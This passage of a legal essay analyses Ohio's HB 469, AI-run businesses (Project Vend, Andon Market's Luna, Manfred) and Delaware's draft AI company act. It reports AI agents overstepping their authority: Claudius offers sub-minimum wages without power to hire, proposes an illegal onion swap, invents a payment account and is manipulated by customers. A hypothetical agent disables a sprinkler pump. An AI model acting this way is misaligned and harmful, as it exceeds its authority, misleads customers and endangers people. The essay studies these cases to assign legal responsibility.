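The 200 approvals do not prove on their own that the directors had lost practical control, because the recommendations might all have been good. Their control depends on whether they would have noticed a bad one. A company could test this by having staff slip a few deliberately flawed recommendations into the board papers each year. If the directors approved those too, their power to refuse would give them very little control.

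English law might treat the manager who writes an AI system's instructions as a shadow director, though the system itself cannot be one. If the directors habitually followed recommendations that the manager had shaped, a court could hold that the manager was directing the board through the software. This would be harder to argue if the manager had only asked for the most profitable option and the system had worked out the rest.

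### Ohio's House Bill 469

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced *H. B. No. 469* in the Ohio General Assembly in September 2025. According to Fox News, he wants to keep humans firmly in control of machines. Most of the bill concerns business, but it also declares AI systems nonsentient, denies them legal personhood and forbids anyone to marry one.

The bill's ban on company roles covers officers, directors, managers and any "similar role" in a legal entity, and makes the appointment of an AI system void. It does not deal with what the system did while in the role. Suppose a bakery names an AI agent as its purchasing manager, and the agent orders $30,000 of flour. If the price of flour then falls, the bakery might try to escape the contract by arguing that the appointment was void. The seller should still win, because the bakery had presented the agent as having authority to buy. But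 the bill could have prevented the argument with a rule like section 161 of the UK's Companies Act, which keeps a director's acts valid even if the appointment turns out to be defective.

The bill also prevents AI systems from owning property. Any assets connected with a system belong to whoever is responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation", which could mean three different companies. If a shop earns $10,000 using a vendor's AI agent, a court would presumably give the money to the shop, but the bill's wording leaves this unclear.

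The liability clause could have a larger effect than the ban on roles. It makes the owner or user who "directed or employed" an AI system responsible for any direct or indirect harm the system causes, even through misuse, and does not mention carelessness. Under the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's reasoning, a courier injured by a software-driven forklift has to prove that someone was careless. Ohio's clause, read literally, would let the courier recover from the warehouse company without that proof. But the next clause requires owners to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and says that failing to do so "may constitute negligence". That provision would be largely unnecessary if owners were liable even when they were careful, so a court might decide that the courier must still prove carelessness.

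Developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects, and none of these companies can escape liability merely by calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained". Owners and developers must also report incidents that cause death, serious injury or major property damage. Strohacker (2025) points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that the bill defines "emergent properties" (behaviour that a system's creators did not anticipate) but never uses the term. The bill therefore has no special rule for such behaviour.

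The veil-piercing clause begins by protecting parent companies and "key stakeholders". They are not liable for breaches of the act unless a claimant proves at least one of the following:

- Someone intentionally gave an AI subsidiary too little money in order to avoid paying damages.
- Someone used the corporate structure to misrepresent, hide or deflect liability for harm caused by AI.
- The parent or stakeholder directly controlled the AI's development, use or risk decisions while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

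Suppose a delivery group puts its driverless vans in a subsidiary with $50,000. A van injures a cyclist, who wins a $900,000 judgment against the subsidiary. If the group's executives chose the vans' safety settings and used the subsidiary as a shield, the cyclist can collect the remaining $850,000 from the group. If they left those decisions to the subsidiary and honestly underestimated the risk, the cyclist gets only the $50,000. The clause also bars companies from using exemptions in Ohio corporate law to "evade responsibility for direct harm caused by AI systems". Reading this as an end to limited liability for all such harm would make the three conditions pointless, so a court would probably read it more narrowly.

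A House committee heard the bill three times in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. The Alliance for Secure AI supported it and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it. The committee had not approved it by April 2026, and the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it by the end of 2026.

### What a ban would change

Bills introduced in the Missouri House of Representatives in 2025 and 2026 proposed a similar ban on AI officers, directors and managers. At least three states have passed narrower laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws do not mention company offices. But all three states have versions of the uniform LLC act, which defines a manager as a "person", so an AI system should not be able to be an LLC's manager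 there. An operating agreement could still adopt a program's decisions, as Bayern proposed.

Ohio's ban would have made little difference to the work of the four announced systems. NetDragon would have had to drop Tang Yu's title, but the software could have kept reviewing leave requests. VITAL could have kept recommending investments. Aiden might not have been affected, since an observer without a vote hardly has a role "similar" to a director's. Samruk-Kazyna would have lost SKAI's vote, but its directors could still have asked for SKAI's recommendation and followed it every time. The ban would not have affected the food storage company, which never gave its software a title.

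Supporters of a ban can fairly answer that titles matter to outsiders, who need to know who can bind a company and whom they can sue. SKAI's seat has given investors a reason to doubt whether the fund's decisions are valid. A ban also makes it harder for human directors to present a machine as a colleague who shares the blame. Companies lose little, because they can still use the software without making it a director. However, a ban might make software's influence less visible. Samruk-Kazyna told the public that software votes on its board, but a company that follows an AI "adviser" just as closely may not disclose it.

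The ban is also easy to avoid. Ohio's text forbids AI systems to "serve" in a manager's role, which might cover a system that makes all the decisions without a title. But the only stated consequence is that the appointment is void, which doesn't affect a company that never made one. A company formed in another state could argue that that state's law governs its choice of officers. An Ohio company could hire one of the nominee directors LoPucki described and let software make the decisions.

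Ohio's oversight duty is better suited to practical control, because it applies whether or not the software has a title. The duty would be more useful if the bill explained what "proper oversight" means. Legislators could require companies to name a person with the authority and information to stop the system, and to test regularly whether directors notice bad recommendations. The food storage company would then have had to put someone in charge of checking its system's advice, and that person might have asked about the power cuts.

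## Businesses run by AI agents: Project Vend, Andon Market and Manfred

Unlike AI "directors" such as Tang Yu, which had titles but little power, the AI agents in three American projects since 2025 have been given real work without holding any legally recognised office. An agent built on Anthropic's AI model Claude ran a small shop in the company's offices. Another, called Luna, has managed a San Francisco boutique since April 2026. In May 2026 a developer announced that an agent called Manfred had formed its own company. Established companies were behind the two shops. American tax and banking rules mean that someone must also be behind Manfred, but it is less clear who.

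### A shop in an office lunchroom

Anthropic set up Project Vend with Andon Labs, a firm that tests how AI systems handle long tasks. For about a month in spring 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a shop consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to the instructions partly reproduced in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers. It could also email wholesalers, but the emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

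The shop lost money. Claudius did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It sold tungsten cubes, which an employee had first requested as a joke, for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced a plan to end discounts, but it brought them back within days. On 1 April it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

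For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. A customer who follows payment instructions from the seller's software has done what the seller asked, so the shop should have to hand over the goods and bear the loss, much as Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake.

The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025). Claudius now ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic thought these compulsory checks were among the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and money-losing weeks became rare. A second agent, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive but was less useful. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, probably because it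 ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same weaknesses. Claudius still had to check with a human before buying anything.

### An onion contract and an underpaid guard

Two episodes in the second phase could have led to legal trouble. In the first, an engineer asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and one side would pay the other the difference between $260 and the market price. If onions rose to 90 cents a pound, the shop would owe the engineer $100. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958.

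Anthropic describes that act as banning contracts of this kind, but the act covers only onion futures made on a "board of trade", meaning an organised exchange. An office chat channel is not one. The deal was probably still illegal, because a contract in which two parties only pay each other the change in a price is generally a swap, and federal law requires most individuals to trade swaps on a regulated exchange. The CFTC, which sued Ooki DAO, could have pursued whichever company was running the shop.

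In the second episode, an employee reported shoplifting. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $16.50. It backed down after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. If the employee had already worked ten hours as a guard with the company's knowledge, that lack of authority would have been a poor defence to a wage claim. California employers owe the minimum wage for work they knowingly permit, even if the worker agreed to less, so the company would have owed at least $165 instead of $100.

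During a vote on what to call the chief executive agent, employees also persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had been elected the shop's actual chief executive. The project's overseers put Seymour Cash back in charge. They could do this because humans had kept formal control, regardless of what Claudius announced.

Project Vend was an easy test in one respect, because most customers worked for the company that set up the shop. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tried a similar machine in their newsroom talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

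### Luna's shop

Andon Labs next opened a shop to the public. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease on Union Street and gave the AI agent Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which also runs on Claude, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras.

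In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog, Luna wrote that it made most of its dozens of daily decisions, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing staff schedules, without human input. When its tools broke or it was unsure about strategy, it asked the "Board", meaning people at Andon Labs. The shop's website also quoted Luna as saying "I own this store".

Software cannot own a shop, and the news site Pirate Wires (2026) identifies Andon Labs as the owner. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Andon Labs also formally employs the staff, on guaranteed pay. A San Francisco shop needs a city business registration and a state permit to sell goods. Only a person or organisation can hold these, so Andon Labs presumably holds them too.

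Liability for the rent is less certain. Stan names the company as the tenant, but according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the company's founders signed the lease. If they signed in their own names or gave a personal guarantee, they could owe the rent themselves.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After about five months it had made no profit and its balance was down to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Some of the money presumably went on stock that is still unsold, so the loss may be smaller than the drop in the balance. But a reporter quoted by Slashdot, who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September, found no other customers and wrote that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running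 the AI. Luna was still in charge on 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

Luna has less practical control than its blog suggests. Felix Carson, a clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it.

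If a less sensible clerk had removed the cover and a customer had touched the wiring, Andon Labs would probably have been vicariously liable for the clerk's carelessness. The company might also have been careless itself if it knew about Luna's error and did nothing. The customer would therefore be better off than the courier hit by a software-driven forklift, who can't base a claim on a driver's carelessness. As long as AI managers need people to do physical work, their mistakes will often cause harm through an employee's actions.

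### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna was, as far as the company knew, the first AI boss to fire a human employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but it had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules, then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna still recommended only a formal warning at first, according to Ynetnews. It later recommended dismissal, and humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

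So humans made the decision on Luna's advice, which puts the dismissal on the first step of the ladder, although most of the shop's daily business is on the third. The humans also chose when to raise the matter and hinted at the answer in their question. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, also thought the people behind the project had led Luna to its decision. Still, there were good reasons for the dismissal. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card after Luna withdrew its permission.

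The employee could sue only Andon Labs, the legal employer. Californian employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, but a handbook that promises warnings first can sometimes create an implied contract to give them. Andon Labs could not defend itself by saying that software wrote the handbook and then lost it, because the company had let Luna set the rules for its staff. Other employees might have an equal pay claim, since an April headline in SFist, the news site Barmann writes for, reported that Luna was paying female employees less. Under California's equal pay law, they would not need to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

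### Where Manfred's forms needed a human

Manfred's developer, Justice Conder, claims that the agent formed its own company, whereas Luna works for one that humans had already formed. Conder runs ClawBank, a project that supplies financial services to AI agents. On 1 May 2026 he announced that Manfred had obtained a tax number, a bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet for its company. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) makes the strongest version of the claim, that "No human signed the founding documents."

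Manfred's first step was to form a company, which it registered in Ohio, according to JBizNews. Other accounts call the company an LLC. Ohio requires a person to sign an LLC's articles, and a resident or company in the state to accept legal papers for it. The signer need not be an owner, and the articles do not list the members, so the public filing would not show who owns Manfred's company. The state might not have noticed if software filled in the form.

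Manfred then applied for a tax number by completing Form SS-4 on the website of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and received it in seconds, according to Claw Times, a site that covers AI agents. Applicants must name a "responsible party", meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls the company or directs its money. Since 2019 the IRS has required all applicants except government bodies to name a human with a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number. It does not accept a stand-in who only helped to set up the company. Manfred has neither number, so either the form named a human as controlling the "zero-human company" or its answers were false.

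Federal rules require the bank to identify and verify any human who owns at least 25% of a company, and also one human with significant responsibility for managing it, such as a chief executive. The second requirement applies even if nobody owns 25%. The Treasury's 2025 exemption for American companies did not remove these checks, because it covered only companies' reports to the government. Only the last step, the wallet, needed no human. Anyone can create the kind of wallet Claw Times describes, in which the user holds the keys, without proving their identity.

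Conder's account of the work could still be true, since an agent could have typed every answer, including a human's name and taxpayer number. But that would be clerical work, and legal responsibility would still fall on the person named on the form. A tax number does not make Manfred a legal person either, because it belongs to the company.

Conder is the only source for the claims that Manfred acted without instructions and that the tax number and account exist. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* describes the formation as "claimed". JBizNews reports that Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account before the company was registered, which is odd because a company that does not yet exist cannot hold an account. Any earlier account must have belonged to somebody else.

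TradeBytes, a crypto news site, names Conder as the developer but does not name the company's owner. Manfred cannot be the owner, because an LLC's members must be persons. The most likely candidates are Conder and his firm, Fraction Software. A zero-member LLC of the kind Bayern proposed would have no owner, but it would still have needed a human for the tax form and the bank.

Manfred's place on the ladder is also uncertain. It was built to trade cryptocurrency but could not yet do so when Conder made his announcement. On the evidence so far, it has performed one function, filing papers, which puts it on the second step. To reach the fourth, it would need to run a business that nobody could stop, but it depends on ClawBank's services.

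### One LLC for every agent

Other agents can now do much the same paperwork. ClawBank said on 1 May that agents using its services could also form companies. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced a service that Meow, a San Francisco company, launched on 28 May. Through it, Claude, ChatGPT and other AI systems can form an LLC or corporation in any US state and open a bank account for it. Meow's customers previously had to form the company themselves, for instance through a filing service that charged $500 or more.

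Meow is open about the human's role. The agent asks for the type of company, the state, the name and the beneficial owner, whose identity a separate service verifies. According to Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, the agent then files the papers in Delaware, applies for the tax number and sends the account application to a partner bank, which does its own review. By default, agents cannot move money on their own.

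Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, advises Meow's customers to form a separate LLC for most agents they run, all owned by one parent company. One of his reasons is security, since an agent taken over by an attacker can spend only the money in its own LLC's account. This is good advice because it reduces the possible loss.

His argument about liability is different, because separate LLCs mostly move the loss to someone else. Suppose Priya runs ten online shops through ten agents. Each shop has its own LLC, which keeps $5,000 and sends the rest of its income to the parent company. One agent orders cheap phone chargers without checking whether they are safe, and a charger starts a fire that does $80,000 of damage to a customer's kitchen. The customer can recover only $5,000 from that LLC. If Priya had run all ten shops through one company, the customer could have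 recovered at least $50,000.

The LLCs would not protect Priya if she had been careless herself, for example by letting the agent buy electrical goods without any safety check. A court might also pierce the veil, or reverse payments to the parent that left the LLC unable to pay its debts. Crawford mentions veil piercing and warns against mixing the companies' money, but keeping the money separate does not rebut a claim that each company had too little of it for its risks. Businesses have long divided themselves up this way, but forming each new company now takes about fifteen minutes, according to Meow.

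### Who could be sued

The table shows whom different claimants would probably sue.

| Business | Step on the ladder | Unpaid supplier | Injured customer | Dismissed employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Third for prices and stock, first for purchases in phase two | Anthropic or Andon Labs, whichever placed the order | Whichever of them ran the shop, possibly both | Nobody, as it hired no staff |
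| Andon Market | Third for daily business, first for the dismissal | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Manfred | Second on the evidence, though its publicity suggests the fourth | The Ohio company | The Ohio company, and Conder or his firm if careless | The Ohio company, if it ever hires anyone |

The suppliers most at risk at Andon Market are probably the local artists who sell on consignment, because the shop pays them only after their work sells, while wholesalers can ask for payment by card before they ship. If Luna sold an artist's vase and didn't pay for it, the artist would have a claim against Andon Labs as a whole, not just against what remains of Luna's $100,000, unless the contract was with a separate company. A customer injured by a defective product would also have a strong claim, because California holds retailers strictly liable for defective goods.

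A claimant could serve legal papers on the registered agent of Manfred's company in Ohio, but the company might have little money. If Manfred had signed a contract with a supplier before the company existed, the supplier could argue that whoever set up the deal was personally bound, as people who contract for an unformed company generally are. To find that person, the supplier could ask the court to order the company's bank to produce its identity records. Tax records would be harder to get because federal law keeps them confidential.

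## Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company Act

Luna and Manfred operated through ordinary companies, whose legal forms assume that people are in charge. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would let a business set up a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with one owner and an AI agent as its manager. AICs could exist only in a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state suspends some of its rules. No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November, according to Quinn.

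The idea came from the state's AI Commission, which legislators had asked to work on a sandbox. Government Technology reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told the commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's company law. She asked whether the state should allow it. Meow's service has since let AI agents file LLC papers in Delaware. In April the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware (2026).

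### An owner and an AI manager

The owner, called the member, can be a human or a Delaware company, partnership or trust. An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, and an AIC without a member dissolves. These rules prevent both a company with no members and a pair of companies that own each other, the two arrangements Bayern proposed.

Under section 81-301, an AI agent manages the AIC and conducts its business, and the operating agreement cannot give that job to people. The section also makes the manager "an agent of the AIC" in the legal sense. This would be a statutory exception to the usual view that software is only a tool, so the ordinary rules on an agent's authority could apply to contracts the software makes.

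The member chooses the AI agent and can change its abilities and training. It can also pay itself from the profits or dissolve the company. If the agent stops working, the member must appoint a replacement within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. The draft gives the member no express power to overrule the agent on a single decision, but the member hardly needs one because it can retrain the agent or switch it off. An AIC would therefore be on the third step of the ladder, where software makes the daily decisions but someone can still override it.

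A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, to dissolve an AIC. Section 81-601 lists four grounds: the AIC has had no AI agent for 30 days, has too little capital, is acting outside its stated purpose, or is breaking the law. Wyoming has nearly the reverse of the first rule, requiring a DAO LLC to dissolve if no human controls it.

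An AIC has power to act only within its stated purpose. The public certificate that creates the company must describe its business in reasonable detail, and the draft treats outsiders as knowing everything in the company's public filings. If an AIC formed to resell office furniture ordered $200,000 of wine, the wine merchant could not claim to have been misled about what the company did. Edison's singers won because the restriction on his agent was secret, but the AIC's would be public. The draft does not settle whether the AIC could refuse to pay. Delaware's corporation law mostly stops companies from escaping contracts by arguing that they lacked the power to make them, and the AIC act should have a similar rule.

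### What the AIC is presumed to know

Section 81-103 addresses a problem that concerned the Law Commission, which is that a company's software may hold information that no employee knows. The section presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training.

Suppose an AIC sells a builder a used forklift. The manufacturer recalled that model in 2023 because of its brakes, and the recall notice was in the agent's training data, but the agent never connected the notice with the forklift. The builder could still sue on the basis that the AIC knew about the brakes, without having to find a human who knew. The same rule would have helped in *Quoine* if B2C2's software had been a learning system run by an AIC, because such a system could presumably have worked out that a price 250 times the market rate was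 a mistake.

The words "can derive" may go too far. A capable model could derive a great many facts if asked the right questions, so the more capable the model, the more its company is presumed to know. The draft uses "presumed" for the agent's knowledge and "deemed" for what outsiders know, which suggests that an AIC could rebut the presumption, but it does not explain how. A reasonable approach would be to let the AIC show that a competent person with the same information would not have derived the fact either.

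The section also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. Ayres and Balkin had proposed much the same rule. The presumption would help a claimant who has to prove intention. But liability insurance usually excludes harm that the insured company intended, so an insurer might cite the presumption to refuse to pay for what was really carelessness. The draft could prevent this by limiting the presumption to claims against the AIC.

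The manager must document every action in a signed record. The sandbox rules define records to include everything an AI agent receives as input or produces as output, which would cover any reasoning it writes down before acting. These records would give claimants useful evidence of what the agent did and sometimes of why it did it.

### Getting into the sandbox

Only an entity formed in Delaware can apply, so an individual who wanted an AIC during the trial would first have to form a company to own it. The applicant must describe the business it wants to test, the risks to customers and others, and how it would close the test down. It must also prove that it and the AIC have enough capital, and swear that it can terminate the agent.

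The Secretary of State, or someone she chooses, would administer the sandbox and have ten business days to review an application and make a recommendation. A committee would then decide, normally within 30 days. Its ten voting members would be the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, four people appointed by the governor and two appointed by the Secretary. Approval would need six votes, and an unsuccessful applicant could not appeal to a court. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward because the Delaware Supreme Court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, where disputes about the tests would go. The Chief Justice could send someone else to the committee, but might still have to sit out some appeals.

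An applicant lists the Delaware laws and licensing rules it wants to be exempt from, and the committee can grant all, some or none of them. A state agency can veto any exemption from a rule it enforces. The state's criminal and consumer protection laws continue to apply, and Delaware cannot waive federal law or the laws of other states. It is hard to judge how much the exemptions matter. Spotlight Delaware asked two people who worked on the proposal which rules applicants might want waived, and neither could predict any. One of them, Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee that produced the draft, said they would find out when companies applied.

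The act's time limits do not fit together well. Each test can last up to 24 months and the sandbox 30, while the act expires 36 months after it becomes law. If the program began six months after enactment, the latest date allowed, the sandbox would close just as the act expired, and the committee's final report would be due up to six months later. Creditors of a dissolved AIC can have three years to sue, which would also run past the expiry date. General rules on expired statutes would probably preserve claims that had already arisen, but legislators could easily remove the doubt.

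### Customers must be companies

An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty". The draft defines a counterparty as an entity, and it defines "entity" to exclude individuals. During the trial, an AIC can therefore deal with companies, partnerships, trusts and government agencies, but not with ordinary consumers.

This rules out a shop like Andon Market, which sells to the public, but an AIC's work could still reach consumers. If an AIC supplied a chatbot to an airline, passengers like Moffatt would rely on the chatbot's answers without being the AIC's counterparties. They could still sue the airline, but nobody would have to tell them they were part of a test.

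The rule creates some odd distinctions. A freelance designer working in her own name could not sell a logo to an AIC as part of its test, but she could if she formed an LLC first. It is also unclear whether an AIC could hire anyone, because employees are individuals and the draft does not specify whether employing them counts as part of the test, so a cautious AIC would get its workers from a staffing company.

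Bystanders get the least protection because nobody has to warn them of the risks. An AIC that delivers goods only to other companies, for example, can still injure a cyclist on the way. The application must describe such risks, so the committee can refuse a dangerous test or attach conditions to it.

Counterparties, by contrast, must receive several disclosures before the AIC deals with them:

- the owner's name and contact details, and its registration number;
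- that the owner and the AIC have liability protection;
- that the state does not endorse the test;
- when the test will end, and that it may end sooner;
- where to complain;
- that the Court of Chancery will hear any dispute.

The list omits how much money the AIC has, which a supplier deciding whether to offer credit would most like to know. It also omits that an AI agent is in charge, although the company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it. The committee can require further disclosures and should add both. The rule about the court could also be a burden. A Californian printing company that an AIC owed $8,000 would have to sue in Delaware, which might cost more than the debt.

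### Stopping a test

The administrator can immediately suspend or end a company's participation and order its AIC dissolved. To do so, the administrator needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has broken, is breaking or is about to break the law. Acting outside the AIC's purpose or harming the state's interests is also enough. The company can appeal to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs, but not to a court. A company dissolved without a hearing might challenge the bar on court appeals as unconstitutional.

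This power is broader than the Court of Chancery's, and it lets the state act before anyone is hurt. It would still be too slow to stop a failure like Knight Capital's, which took 45 minutes, so the owner would have to act first. The draft improves on Wyoming's laws by requiring applicants to describe their emergency measures in advance. But it does not require spending limits or human monitoring of the agent, and the state would learn of most problems from the owner's reports.

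The public might not learn what companies report to the administrator or committee, because the records they submit are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials can share those records with other regulators, grand juries and state auditors, and use them in government lawsuits. The committee may publish interim results but does not have to. The exemption covers only what the state holds, so it should not stop a claimant from demanding the AIC's own records in a lawsuit. However, the owner has to keep those records for only two years after the test, while some creditors have three years to sue.

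### The liability shield

Section 81-303 starts with ordinary limited liability, under which the member does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member.

It then limits two arguments that claimants might use to get around this. One is that the AIC was only the member's "instrumentality", much as software is normally a tool of whoever uses it. The other is that the AIC was the member's legal agent. Neither argument is enough to make the member liable if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time. If it was not, the claimant can make either argument but still has to prove it.

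Even when the AIC has enough capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to cover someone who should have known that the law prohibited such conduct. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. As with an LLC, the member remains liable for its own wrongs, such as carelessly configuring the agent.

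Under section 81-102, an AIC is adequately capitalized only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its total liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, such as a claim that a court has not yet decided.
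- Its cash and similar assets at least equal the minimum capital amount.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum. The draft contains no figure and no method for calculating one.

The member must put in enough cash at the start to meet this test. Section 81-402 also requires it to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". If the member does not, section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf.

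Creditors of ordinary Delaware LLCs already have a similar but much narrower power. An opinion on the Delaware Courts website describes a man who lent money to a friend's company, which was supposed to repay him from a contribution its co-founder had promised. The co-founder never made the contribution, so the lender sued to enforce the promise. That co-founder had agreed to contribute under the company's agreement, whereas an AIC's member would owe whatever the capital test required, with no upper limit.

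### A $10 million loss

Alder LLC, an imaginary Delaware software company, forms an AIC to manage cooling and fire protection in other companies' warehouses. The Secretary of State sets the minimum capital amount at $250,000, and Alder puts in $1 million in cash. The AIC has no debts. One night its agent switches off a sprinkler pump to save electricity. A fire spreads to the building next door and destroys $10 million of furniture belonging to an importer that has never heard of the AIC. A court holds the AIC liable for the full amount.

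Before the fire, the AIC had $1 million in assets and needed just over $250,000, so it met the fourth condition. After the fire, it owes $10 million and needs more than $10.25 million in assets, but has only $1 million. Read literally, section 81-402 requires Alder to contribute the missing $9.25 million, and section 81-403 lets the importer enforce that duty. The importer would recover everything, and Alder would be worse off than the owner of an ordinary LLC, who could have let the company fail.

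The importer's lawyers would rely on the word "must" and add that Alder owes the contribution to the AIC under a separate section, so it is not paying the AIC's debt merely because it is the member. The power to enforce contributions would also do little for creditors if the duty to contribute disappeared whenever a large claim arose, since that is when they need it.

Alder's lawyers would answer that this reading makes the shield useless, because Alder would have to pay whenever the AIC could not, which is the only time an owner needs limited liability. They could also point out that the shield protects the member from liability "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", and that the exceptions for fraud and unauthorised business would hardly be needed if the member always had to cover the AIC's losses. Too little capital is a ground for dissolving an AIC, which suggests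 that the drafters expected some AICs to run out of money and close. Creditors who bring late claims against the member of a dissolved AIC can collect no more than the member received when the company closed. On this view, Alder has to keep the AIC funded for its normal business but does not have to rescue it after a disaster.

The table shows the results, ignoring legal costs and other creditors.

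| Reading of the draft | Alder's other assets | Alder adds | Importer receives | Importer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shield prevails | Any amount | Nothing | $1 million | $9 million |
| The top-up duty prevails | $20 million | $9.25 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| The top-up duty prevails | $3 million | $3 million | $4 million | $6 million |

The last row shows a weakness that remains even on the importer's reading. During the trial every member must be an entity, so the people who own Alder have limited liability of their own. Alder must prove that it has enough capital when it applies, but the draft does not require it to keep enough afterward. A founder could put a thinly funded company between herself and the AIC.

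A court could reasonably side with the importer, based on the wording of the duty, or with Alder, based on the purpose of the act. The principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive for companies to take part, and compared it to an LLC's. That supports Alder, although an interview is weak evidence of what legislators mean by a bill they have not yet debated. According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would provide the protection its supporters intend.

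If this argument fails, the importer could argue that the AIC never had "sufficient capital" for its business, because a company that controls fire protection in large warehouses can easily cause more than $1 million of damage. If that argument succeeded, Alder would lose the extra protection against claims that the AIC was its instrument or agent.

Legislators could settle the main question in one sentence, for instance by capping the top-up duty at the minimum capital amount. Such a cap would leave the importer with a $9 million loss unless the AIC also had to carry insurance. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it, although a $10 million policy would be much cheaper than keeping $10 million in the bank. Insurers may need time to work out what to offer. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* suggests that AICs could be an entirely new challenge for companies that insure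 directors and officers, since an AIC has no directors or officers.

### Who can sue for the company

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued for the draft in a July *Fortune* article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for legal and compliance work. He also co-wrote the 2023 *Science* essay that recommended putting AI systems inside legal entities. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC can sue and be sued "at the agent's direction". Zeberkiewicz likewise said that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits.

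Under section 81-702, only the member can start or maintain a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. If a customer owes the AIC $50,000, the agent can send reminders, but only the member can sue. The agent could probably still direct the AIC's defence when someone else sues, because the section does not cover that. The limit on starting lawsuits is sensible, since software could otherwise file thousands of them without any person or ordinary company deciding that they were worth bringing.

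But the section also protects the member from claims by the AIC. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, and must return any payment it took knowing this would leave the AIC with too little capital. If Alder had broken these rules by withdrawing $900,000 the day before the fire, the AIC would have a claim against Alder that only Alder could bring. The importer could try to use its power over contributions instead, or force the AIC into bankruptcy, where a trustee could pursue the money. It would be simpler to let creditors enforce all of the member's duties once an AIC cannot pay its debts.

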